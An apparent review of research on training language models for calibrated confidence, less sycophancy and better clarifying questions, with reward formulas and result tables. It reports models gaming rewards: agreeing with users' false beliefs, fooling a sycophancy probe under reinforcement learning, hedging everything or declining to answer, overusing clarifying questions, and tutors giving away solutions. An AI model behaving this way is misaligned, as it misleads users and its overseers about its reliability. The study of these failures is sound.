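Both methods reduced calibration error with little change in accuracy, but the error remained large on the harder questions. Results for Mistral 7B were similar. On CommonsenseQA, for example, its error fell from 0.177 to 0.116 with PPO-M and to 0.131 with PPO-C, while accuracy fell by one to two percentage points. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, barely changed for either model.

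Neither method uses a proper scoring rule, so neither makes 60% the best confidence to state for an answer that is right 60% of the time. The PPO-C adjustment is linear in the stated score s, so the best score to state is 100% for an answer likely to earn an above-average reward and 0% for any other. PPO-M only compares scores of 7 to 10 with scores of 0 to 3.

Both methods use ratings in place of an answer key, so developers do not need to know which answers are right, but the raters' mistakes carry over into training. If raters chose a fluent falsehood over a clumsy correction, PPO-M would train the reward model to favour high confidence in the falsehood.

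### Calibration rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT (2025) used checked answers and a proper scoring rule in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the combined reward described above. They started from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B and had it reason about a question, answer it, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone.

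The researchers used two sets of training questions. One came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 examples, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The other set contained 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Mathematics accuracy | Calibration error |
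|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The calibration reward removed most of the remaining calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the correctness-only reward, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% on HotpotQA and 99% on mathematics, which suggests that the model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. Its calibration error still fell during training because its accuracy rose more than its confidence, as in most of the ordinary PPO runs on Llama 3.

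The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Prompting the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, and skipping it cut the length of its responses by more than half.

Developers could instead train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. In the MIT tests, this gave an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, nearly as good as RLCR. On mathematics, the second model also separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did (an area under the ROC curve of 0.78 compared with 0.67). The main drawback is having to train and run two large models.

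Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Their reward for stated confidence is algebraically identical to the MIT reward, though it looks different. After training, accuracy on factual questions rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, and calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of errors given with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. More recent work varies the source of the confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the stated number with a readout from the model that training can adjust directly.

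Calibration rewards need a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues used software to check the mathematics and required an exact text match on HotpotQA. Exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, which would train the model to be underconfident in such answers. Many questions people ask assistants, such as whether to end a friendship, have no answer key. Developers can use raters' verdicts instead, but a proper scoring rule would then reward the model for predicting what raters will approve, even when the raters are mistaken.

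### From numbers to words

A numerical confidence score is easy to evaluate but often sounds odd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They first train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence, then have a second model rewrite the answer with hedges that match the scores. A developer can change the style of the hedges for different readers without retraining the first model.

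The training aims for what Liu and colleagues call faithful calibration, in which a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it repeats the same answer across attempts. Ordinary calibration compares confidence with accuracy instead. A model that recommends draining a phone battery in all ten attempts is faithful if it states 100% confidence, even though the advice is wrong. Consistency can be measured without an answer key, but the researchers also rewarded correctness and ordinary calibration, so their full method still required an answer key.

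"Metacognitive feedback" is an additional signal based on how well the model judges its own performance. After writing an answer, the model predicts what share of its sentences have faithful confidence scores. If the prediction is F and the true share is G, the accuracy of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (F − G)²

In this type of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. When an answer's faithfulness is above average, Liu and colleagues multiply the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. For example, if 80% of an answer's scores are faithful, the multiplier is 1.96 if the model predicted 60% and 1.51 if it predicted 10%.

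The team trained several models on a single dataset and tested them on ten tasks. In the best case, metacognitive feedback improved results by 63% compared with standard reinforcement learning. The method as a whole preserved accuracy.

Human evaluators preferred the rewritten hedges to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. This shows that people liked the wording, but not that it helped them decide which answers to trust. In the user studies, first-person hedges made people's answers more accurate but reduced their confidence in the assistant, which suggests that people may not always prefer the wording that helps them.

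Guo and colleagues tried a simpler form of wording. They trained a model to write the marker "uncertain" in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact, so that another program could look the fact up before the model committed to an answer. The rewards were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when p is below about 57%. Even when p is low, a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one, so the training doesn't encourage deliberately wrong answers.

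Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this gain is probably misleading because the model mostly learned to finish its answers. The researchers graded the final answer line, and the share of responses with a proper one rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Among those responses, accuracy was about 30% before training and 28.5% after.

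### Hedging everything

A model could avoid penalties by expressing doubt about everything, but it would then be useless to someone who needs to know which answers to check. Calibration error does not always reveal this problem. The MIT reward uses a proper scoring rule, so it is higher when a model distinguishes its strong answers from its weak ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of six questions and a 15% chance on each of four others. Its average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence every time, and about 0.50 if it states 90% for the six and 15% for the four.

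RLCR improved the model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the area under the ROC curve was 0.50 with the correctness-only reward, no better than chance, and 0.69 with the calibration reward. The gain was modest, and many wrong answers still received higher confidence than right ones.

PPO-C seems instead to have lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike. On CommonsenseQA, the Llama model's implied average confidence fell from 94% to 82%, assuming that it was overconfident in every group of answers. But compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-C left the area under the curve at 0.58 on CommonsenseQA and lowered it from 0.54 to 0.49 on TruthfulQA. Leng and colleagues write that their methods consistently improve this measure, but these results do not support that.

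The form of the penalty can also encourage too much caution. Under the Brier score, a model that is right 60% of the time does worse by 0.04 on average if it states either 80% or 40% instead of 60%. One alternative that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. This rule is also proper, but for the same model, overstating confidence by 20 percentage points lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while understating it by 20 points lowers it by 0.038. Understating is therefore safer for a model that cannot judge its chances exactly. In the experiments, rewards of this kind tended to produce less confident models than rewards that penalized understatement more.

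The threshold rule risks making the model decline too often. Heavy training at penalties of 3 and 9 points could produce an assistant that rarely answers, because declining every question would have beaten all four commercial models at those settings. Stating the threshold in the prompt lets the same model be cautious about medicine and answer more freely in a pub quiz. But as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold, so the assistant or its developer has to guess how much a mistake would matter.

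Models can also use too many markers, so Guo and colleagues took away reward when a response contained more than two. They also added a small classifier that used the model's internal activity to decide which marked answers needed a search for more evidence. The system flagged 88.2% of wrong answers, compared with 15.1% before training, and 83.2% of the answers it flagged were wrong. However, about 71% of the trained model's answers across the six datasets were wrong, so flagging answers at random would have been right about 71% of the time if the test questions were similarly difficult.

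### Unfamiliar questions and later ratings

Calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others. Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA models on six other datasets and the mathematics models on five:

| Reward | Trained on HotpotQA: accuracy, calibration error | Trained on mathematics: accuracy, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 53.3%, 0.40 | 47.8%, 0.45 |
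| Correctness only | 53.9%, 0.46 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
| Correctness and calibration | 56.2%, 0.21 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

The calibration reward roughly halved the error on unfamiliar questions, while the correctness-only reward made it worse than in the pretrained model. But the halved error was still 0.21, seven times the 0.03 on HotpotQA itself. When the researchers sampled the model repeatedly on the same question, it also sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers.

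To try to improve the mathematics model, the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning. This lowered the error on unfamiliar questions to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below that of the pretrained model. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

In these tests, researchers asked models for a confidence score, which people seldom do in ordinary conversation. A model could learn to give an honest score when asked and still give unhedged answers otherwise. Liu and colleagues address this by rewriting the answer itself, but users don't benefit from the training if an assistant shows them neither the score nor a matching hedge.

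Human ratings could also undo some of the improvement. The MIT experiments used no human ratings, whereas a commercial assistant would usually receive both kinds of training. If a developer added a rater signal worth 0.2 times the stated confidence to the MIT reward, the average reward would be 2pq − q² + 0.2q, where p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence. This is highest when q = p + 0.1, so the best confidence to state for an answer that is right 60% of the time would be 70%. In this case, a proper scoring rule would limit the effect of the raters' bias but not remove it.

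## Trials of removing the reward for agreement and polish

A developer who wants to stop rewarding agreement or polish can intervene in the ratings, in the reward model's score, or when someone judges the answer. A trial of any of these interventions also has to measure what the model does when the user is right. An assistant that always contradicts users would never endorse a false belief, but if 80% of users' claims were true, it would be wrong 80% of the time.

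### Pairs in which the flattering answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that reward models choose jargon and vagueness far more often than people do, and they tried to correct this by changing the training data. They picked pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had a given trait, and GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add flattery, padding, jargon, lists or vagueness. They then paired each rewrite with the original chosen answer, which they labelled as the better of the two. They fine-tuned the reward models on the enlarged data, mixing in some ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the machine-made pairs from distorting the models' other judgements.

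The share of test pairs on which the reward models contradicted the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the answer with the trait halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, the general test of reward models, hardly moved. But the improvement was uneven:

| Trait | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
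| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

The reward models had not favoured the last two traits more than people did, so there was no excess to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the result overcorrection.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why training overshoots. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one and adds b points for flattery. The predicted probability that the chosen answer beats a flattering rewrite of the rejected one is then σ(1 − b), which is 62% when b is 0.5, 73% when b is 0 and 88% when b is −1. Since the flattering version is always the rejected one in the added pairs, the training loss keeps decreasing as b falls below zero. A safer design would show people the same answer with and without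 the flattery and record which they prefer. If they were indifferent, the labels would split evenly and the best value of b would be 0.

The rise in disagreement on sycophancy is small, about four pairs in a hundred, and the human votes on those pairs were no more consistent than chance. A bigger limitation is that the flattery test used questions of opinion, so it can't show whether the repaired reward models are better at recognising a false belief. Bharadwaj and colleagues also did not train an assistant with the repaired models, so we don't know whether users would notice the difference.

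### The smallest penalty on agreement

The second option corrects the reward and leaves the ratings unchanged. Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems describe how training amplifies a reward gap, propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They ask what is the smallest λ that keeps training from making such agreement more common than it was in the starting model.

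The answer follows from the reweighting formula. As before, p is the starting model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing answers and corrections. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−βλ), so

agreement after training = p × m₁e^(−βλ) / [p × m₁e^(−βλ) + (1 − p) × m₀]

This equals p when m₁e^(−βλ) = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

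If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, training reduces agreement without help and the penalty is zero.

In the battery example, the starting model agrees 40% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more than every correction, and β is 2. The weights are e¹ for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, so the smallest penalty that prevents amplification is λ = ½ × ln(e) = 0.5. Without a penalty, agreement rises to 64%. A penalty of 0.25 limits the rise to 52%, and a penalty of 0.5 keeps agreement at the 40% the model had before any ratings. A penalty of 1 reduces it to 20%.

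Of all the ways to keep agreement at or below its starting rate, this penalty gives the result closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It moves probability from agreeing answers to corrections without changing the relative probabilities within either group. If ordinary RLHF would have made a clear correction more likely than a muddled one, the clear correction stays more likely by the same ratio.

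The penalty equals the reward gap only when all answers of the same kind earn the same reward. Suppose half the agreeing answers earn 1 and half earn 0, while every correction earns 0. The average gap is still 0.5, but the required penalty is 0.72 at β = 2 and 0.93 at β = 10, because stronger optimisation shifts more probability to the agreeing answers that score highest. A developer who increases β therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

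Calculating λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not apply to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level across all prompts with false beliefs, but agreement on individual prompts can still change. For example, suppose two prompts both start at 40% agreement, one with a gap of 1 and the other with no gap. At β = 2, a shared penalty of about 0.55 keeps the average at 40%, but agreement rises to 62% on the first prompt and falls to 18% on the second.

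### A detector that training can fool

To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which answers agree with the user and which of the users' beliefs are false. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside the reward model and subtracted a penalty for them from the reward. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, with the weights fitted to labelled examples so that the sum is high for one kind of text and low for another. Optimising for the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic.

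According to Shapira and colleagues, that test used best-of-N selection, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can make answers that the probe misjudges steadily more common. Shapira and colleagues consider this the main danger, because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a detector may not be able to distinguish a neutral answer from a soft endorsement. Their own analysis of the penalty is theoretical.

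When training is heavy, the penalty can fail even if the detector misses only a small share of agreeing answers. Suppose it misses one in ten, perhaps because the answer omits the word "yes" but explains how to drain the battery. The starting model then gives detectable agreement 36% of the time, undetectable agreement 4% and corrections 60%. With a gap of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5, total agreement rises only from 40% to 44% at β = 2. At β = 10, it rises to 91%, but the detector flags only 5% of answers, so the penalty would appear to the developer to have worked.

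Mistaking a true belief for a false one causes the opposite problem, because penalizing agreement with it can make the model dispute true statements. Suppose the user is right, the starting model agrees 80% of the time, and raters who can't check the claim give agreement the same 0.5 advantage. At β = 2, ordinary training would raise agreement to 92%. A penalty of 0.5 for agreeing would keep it at 80%, and a penalty of 1 would lower it to 60%, so the model would dispute true statements twice as often as at the start. A developer who could reliably identify false beliefs would avoid this, but they would also have something close to an answer key and could reward correct answers directly.

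*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) presents a method that does not need a list of false beliefs. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule designed for surveys in which nobody knows the right answers. The model responds to the same prompt many times and predicts its other responses each time. An answer scores the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, and a further term rewards good predictions. If 60% of the responses correct the user about batteries when the prediction was 40%, a correction scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Agreement, with an actual share of 40% and a predicted share of 60%, scores −0.41.

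The paper proves that, under its assumptions and with many responses, a response that repeats the user's view earns less reward on average than one that gives the model's own answer. The proof does not establish what behavior training would produce. The rule also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so a model whose own answer is the myth about batteries would be rewarded for repeating it.

### Judging after the consequences

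Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, as the customers did in Liang and colleagues' online shop. That shop came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (2025) by Liang, Hu and colleagues, which also tried a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

The remedy delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a plausible outcome of the conversation. A language model simulates this outcome, such as the customer buying the television and finding that it has no 8K screen. The developer then uses the rating for PPO or DPO as usual. Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. It served users better than training on immediate ratings, both in simulations and in a study with human participants. Models trained this way also did better on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, although the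 training was unrelated to those questions.

In the shop setting, training on immediate ratings raised Llama 3 8B's false claims about missing features from 11.8% to 67.9%, multiplying their odds by about 16. If later ratings favoured honesty as strongly as the immediate ones favoured the false claim, ideal training would divide the original odds by 16, and the rate would fall from 11.8% to below 1%. This last figure is calculated from the reweighting formula, not measured in the trial.

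Judging accuracy in hindsight is more promising than penalising agreement, because it doesn't inherently favour disagreement. If the assistant says a television has an 8K screen, and the customer buys it and finds that it does, the customer will be pleased with the answer. But people mostly learn about the option they chose. If the assistant talks a customer out of buying a good television, the customer may never discover the mistake. Hindsight can therefore still favour an assistant that is too discouraging, unless the evaluator also sees what the rejected product was like.

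The method also depends on consequences that arrive soon or that a model can simulate correctly. Draining a phone battery, for example, harms it over months. If the simulation reflected the user's mistaken belief about this, it would describe a satisfied user with a healthy battery, and the rating would reward the wrong advice more strongly than before.

### More accurate or merely more contrary

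Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether training makes models contrary, in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They asked four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) questions and followed up on the answers. When the first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, the model received a passage supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. A good model keeps its answer in the first case and changes it in the second.

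Before any intervention, three of the models abandoned between 50% and 74% of their right answers on average. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, abandoned 17%. The researchers then used DPO to train each model to keep right answers under pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. The table gives the changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Questions | Training | Gave way without evidence | Accepted evidence in a note | Accepted evidence from the user | First answers right |
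|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | resist pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 | +5.0 |
| | both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 | 0.0 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | +7.8 |
| | both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| | both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 | +2.6 |
| Mathematics (AQuA) | resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | −5.7 |
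| | both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Training to resist pressure improved every measure on obscure facts, but on fact-checking it made the model contrary and less accurate. A sycophancy test that measured only the first column would have counted both results as successes. On a separate set of fact-checking questions, Ma and colleagues measured rates of 91% for giving way and 80% for accepting a note. If the model began near those rates, then after training it still gave way to an unsupported suggestion about 58% of the time but accepted a correct note containing evidence only about 26% of the time.

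For the two Llama models and Gemma 3 4B, training to resist pressure reduced unsupported changes on all four sets of questions. In nine of these 12 cases, the model also became less willing to accept at least one of the two forms of evidence. Qwen3 8B, the steadiest model before the training, gave in to pressure more often afterward on every set. The training data probably encourage stubbornness, since a model that ignored all objections would give the right response in every example.

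Training on both skills worked much better but was still unreliable. Both improved together in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set. This is evidence that the training data has to include both examples in which the user is wrong and the model should keep its answer, and examples in which it should give in. The same concern applies to the OLMo model that gave way only 0.6% of the time after Blank and colleagues swapped its training labels, because a model could reach that rate either through good judgement or by never changing its answer.

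Much larger models show a similar association. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how often models switched to an answer that someone else suggested. Half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and the rest were right answers to questions it had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus look far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Sonnet's rate rose by 20 points to 98%, while Opus's rose by only 6 points to 27%. The researchers acknowledge that Opus may have been surer of its answers, and the comparison doesn't show which part of Anthropic's training made the difference.

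The researchers also tested each model with and without a remedy. The remedies were system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and, in two open models, adjustments to internal activity. They made models less willing to follow reliable sources as well as users, although the prompts mentioned only the user. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones). Setting a tiny set of weights to zero in open models also caused both declines, while leaving most other abilities intact.

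Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that models agree with false beliefs largely because they weigh information poorly, and that approval-seeking plays a smaller part than researchers usually assume. In one test, they told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief skewed the answer by a similar amount in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that the models adjusted their answers to please a reader. But earlier training on ratings may still have taught them to give users' claims too much weight. The models did follow an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

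If the same mechanism produces both sycophancy and useful agreement, penalizing all agreement will tend to damage the useful kind. But the two may be separable. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) switched off particular attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) and greatly reduced sycophancy with little loss of factual accuracy. They also found that a different set of heads responds when a user offers no opinion and only asks, "Are you sure?" However, a model can remain factually accurate and still ignore a correction, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether useful agreement was preserved.

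Mohsin and Fox (2026) argue in *Pressure, What Pressure?* that a single reward score confuses two faults, giving way to pressure and ignoring the evidence in the prompt. They replaced it with a reward that has five parts: resistance to pressure, faithfulness to the supplied context, consistency, a penalty on agreement, and factual correctness. A model that disagreed with everything would lose reward for at least faithfulness and correctness. Training reduced sycophancy in all five models they tried. On the question set created by Sharma and colleagues, it cut sycophancy towards a suggested answer by up to 17 percentage points, even though the training had included no prompts of that kind. This best-case figure doesn't show how the models respond when the suggested answer is right.

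Prompting experiments also suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy without making models stubborn. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to work out what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. For the battery question, the model would consider how it would reply to someone who believed in frequent top-ups, and notice that the chemistry is the same in both cases. Developers could train models on answers written this way, and use Ma's two-part test to check whether a model had learned to make the comparison or only to disagree.

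## Trials of training models to ask and diagnose before answering

A model that resists a user's false beliefs can still fail when the user's request is unclear. Someone who writes "My phone dies by noon, how do I fix it?" may have a worn battery, a faulty charger or an app that never stops running. An assistant that guesses the cause can give sound advice about the wrong problem. A clarifying question would help, but people who rate single replies cannot see the better answer it could lead to.

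### What a question is worth

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If asking a question leads to a right answer 95% of the time, but the extra turn reduces the value to the user by 0.2, asking is worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. When a request has two equally likely readings, answering at once is worth only 0.5, so the assistant should ask. If one reading is 90% likely, answering at once is worth 0.9, so the assistant should answer without asking. For example, if someone wants to drain a phone battery, it would rarely be worth asking which phone they have, because nearly all modern phones use the same kind of battery.

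Someone rating a single reply sees the 0.2 penalty for the extra turn but not the correct answer that follows 95% of the time. A rater who interprets the question the way the assistant guessed may even give the guess full marks. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) describes people's clarifying questions as a similar balance between caution and the pressure to act.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One response supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other asked about such choices first. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the code because it looked more complete. A test of immediate success gave both responses zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the researchers simulated the next two or three turns,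 the question scored much higher, and the program it led to passed every test.

### Rating after the next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested whether later ratings teach a model to ask better questions. They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, with answers from several annotators. Some questions had more than one right answer because people could read them differently, for example when "football" could mean two sports. The method has five steps:

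1. Treat each recorded answer as the goal of a different simulated user.
2. Generate six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have one model write each user's reply to each clarifying question, and another model answer in the light of that reply.
4. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who finally get the answer they wanted. Score the direct answer in the same way, and prefer it in a tie.
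5. Train the model with DPO on the resulting preferences.

If four users type the same words, a direct answer that satisfies one of them scores 25%, while a clarifying question that leads three of them to the right answer scores 75%.

For comparison, the researchers had an ordinary reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, rank the same clarifying questions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine how many of the system's answers were right with how many of the wanted answers it found:

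| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, ratings after the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ratings after the next turn were about 4 to 6 points better for all three models. But every model in the last three rows always asked a question, so the comparison concerns which questions are useful. It does not test the researchers' suspicion that ordinary raters prefer a presumptuous answer over a question, which might explain why models rarely ask questions after preference training.

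Asking also raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with one right answer, where there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. The simulated users may instead have given too much away, because the model that wrote their replies had access to the answer. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply could still hint at it in a way that a user who didn't know the answer could not.

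The scoring also penalizes an extra turn only in a tie. Always asking raised Llama 2's overall score from 21.1 to 32.8, about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If F1 is a fair measure of value to the user, a penalty of 0.2 per question would more than cancel that gain.

A version that could choose between asking and answering asked on 56% of questions and scored 24.3 with Llama 2, compared with 23.4 when the same share of questions was chosen at random. The model's choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices and 59.0% for a separate model trained to make this decision. These labels are an imperfect standard, because clarifying an ambiguous question doesn't help if the model cannot answer any version of it. Even so, Zhang and colleagues had much more success teaching models which clarifying questions to ask than teaching them to decide when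 to ask.

### Learning when to ask

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) focuses on when a model should ask a question and when it should answer. Its method, action-based contrastive self-training, starts from conversations in which the right action at each point is already known. Each training pair contrasts a reply that takes the right action with one that takes the other.

During training, the model also writes its own replies. If a reply takes the wrong action, it becomes the rejected example. If it takes the right one, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer, and the quality of that answer determines whether the exchange counts as chosen or rejected. DPO then updates the model.

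In one test, a simulated user wanted a company's total liabilities for 2018 but did not specify the year, and the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model trained only to imitate examples gave the 2019 figure. The model trained with the new method asked which year the user meant.

The researchers tested Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on questions about financial tables. After training on 50 conversations, it had these F1 scores:

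| Training | Choosing to ask or answer | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| Contrastive, without simulated later turns | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Contrastive, complete method | 82.2 | 57.2 |

In the ordinary DPO pairs, the preferred reply came from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model, whether or not either reply asked a question. Contrasting actions produced most of the improvement in timing, while simulating later turns mainly helped the model use what the user told it.

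With 250 training conversations, the advantage shrank. Imitation scored 86.9 on timing, ordinary DPO 87.7 and the complete method 89.6. On database requests that the researchers had made ambiguous by altering clear ones, a model trained by imitation alone chose the right action 99.8% of the time. Artificial ambiguity may therefore be much easier to detect than ambiguity in ordinary requests.

CollabLLM trains models without labels for when to ask a question. It scores a reply by simulating the conversation that follows, rewarding task success and interactivity and penalizing length. Wu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B this way on programming tasks, then tested it on questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the starting model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

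If one request in five were ambiguous, these rates would produce about 11 useful questions and 22 needless ones in every 100 requests. The reward for interactivity may partly explain the needless questions, since even a needless question makes a conversation more interactive.

### Diagnosis in medicine

Sometimes the user's meaning is clear but the cause of the problem is not. A diagnostic response asks for the facts needed to identify the cause before it proposes a solution. In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in medicine with a method called ALFA.

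One trial broke a good clinical question into six attributes. The question should be clear, focused, answerable by the patient, medically accurate, relevant to the diagnosis and free of wording that favours one diagnosis. For example, asking about a family history of breast cancer is more focused than asking whether anyone in the family has been sick.

The researchers collected follow-up questions from a Reddit medical advice forum. For each attribute, such as clarity, a large language model wrote a better and a worse version of each question. These two versions and the original formed three pairs per attribute. An AI judge checked the pairs, and the researchers discarded the 13.9% in which it disagreed with the intended ranking. They then trained a separate model for each attribute and averaged the models' weights.

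To test the result, they used 302 multiple-choice health problems. The trained model saw the patient's first description and put questions to a simulated patient, and a separate component chose the diagnosis or other answer. Accuracy was as follows:

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Imitating human questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
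| Pairs labelled only better or worse | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Pairs for six attributes, with DPO | 87.7% | 88.1% |

The larger model made 56.6% fewer errors than its starting model, but imitating human questions alone produced most of this gain. The attribute pairs added only three percentage points of accuracy, or nine of the 302 problems, which could be chance. They helped the smaller model more. Leaving out the attribute on leading wording reduced the smaller model's accuracy the most, to 81.8%.

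Even expert ratings of single questions did not reliably predict diagnostic accuracy. The researchers trained another version of the smaller model with PPO, using one reward model that combined the six attributes. Medical experts preferred its questions 86% of the time and GPT-4o 98%, but its diagnostic accuracy was 84.4%, lower than the 86.8% reached by a PPO version whose questions GPT-4o preferred only 65% of the time.

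Li and colleagues suggest that some excellent questions went unanswered because the simulated patients had information only about what people on Reddit had thought to ask. Simulated patients can therefore be less informative than real ones, as well as too helpful. None of these tests involved real patients.

### Tutors that question before explaining

A tutor often knows the answer and asks questions so that the student will work it out. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a Qwen2.5 7B tutor in conversations with a simulated student. After each conversation about a mathematics problem, the student attempted the problem several times. The reward was

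reward = share of attempts solved − λ if an AI judge rejected the teaching

The judges checked whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether its guidance was helpful, so a larger λ puts more weight on good teaching.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
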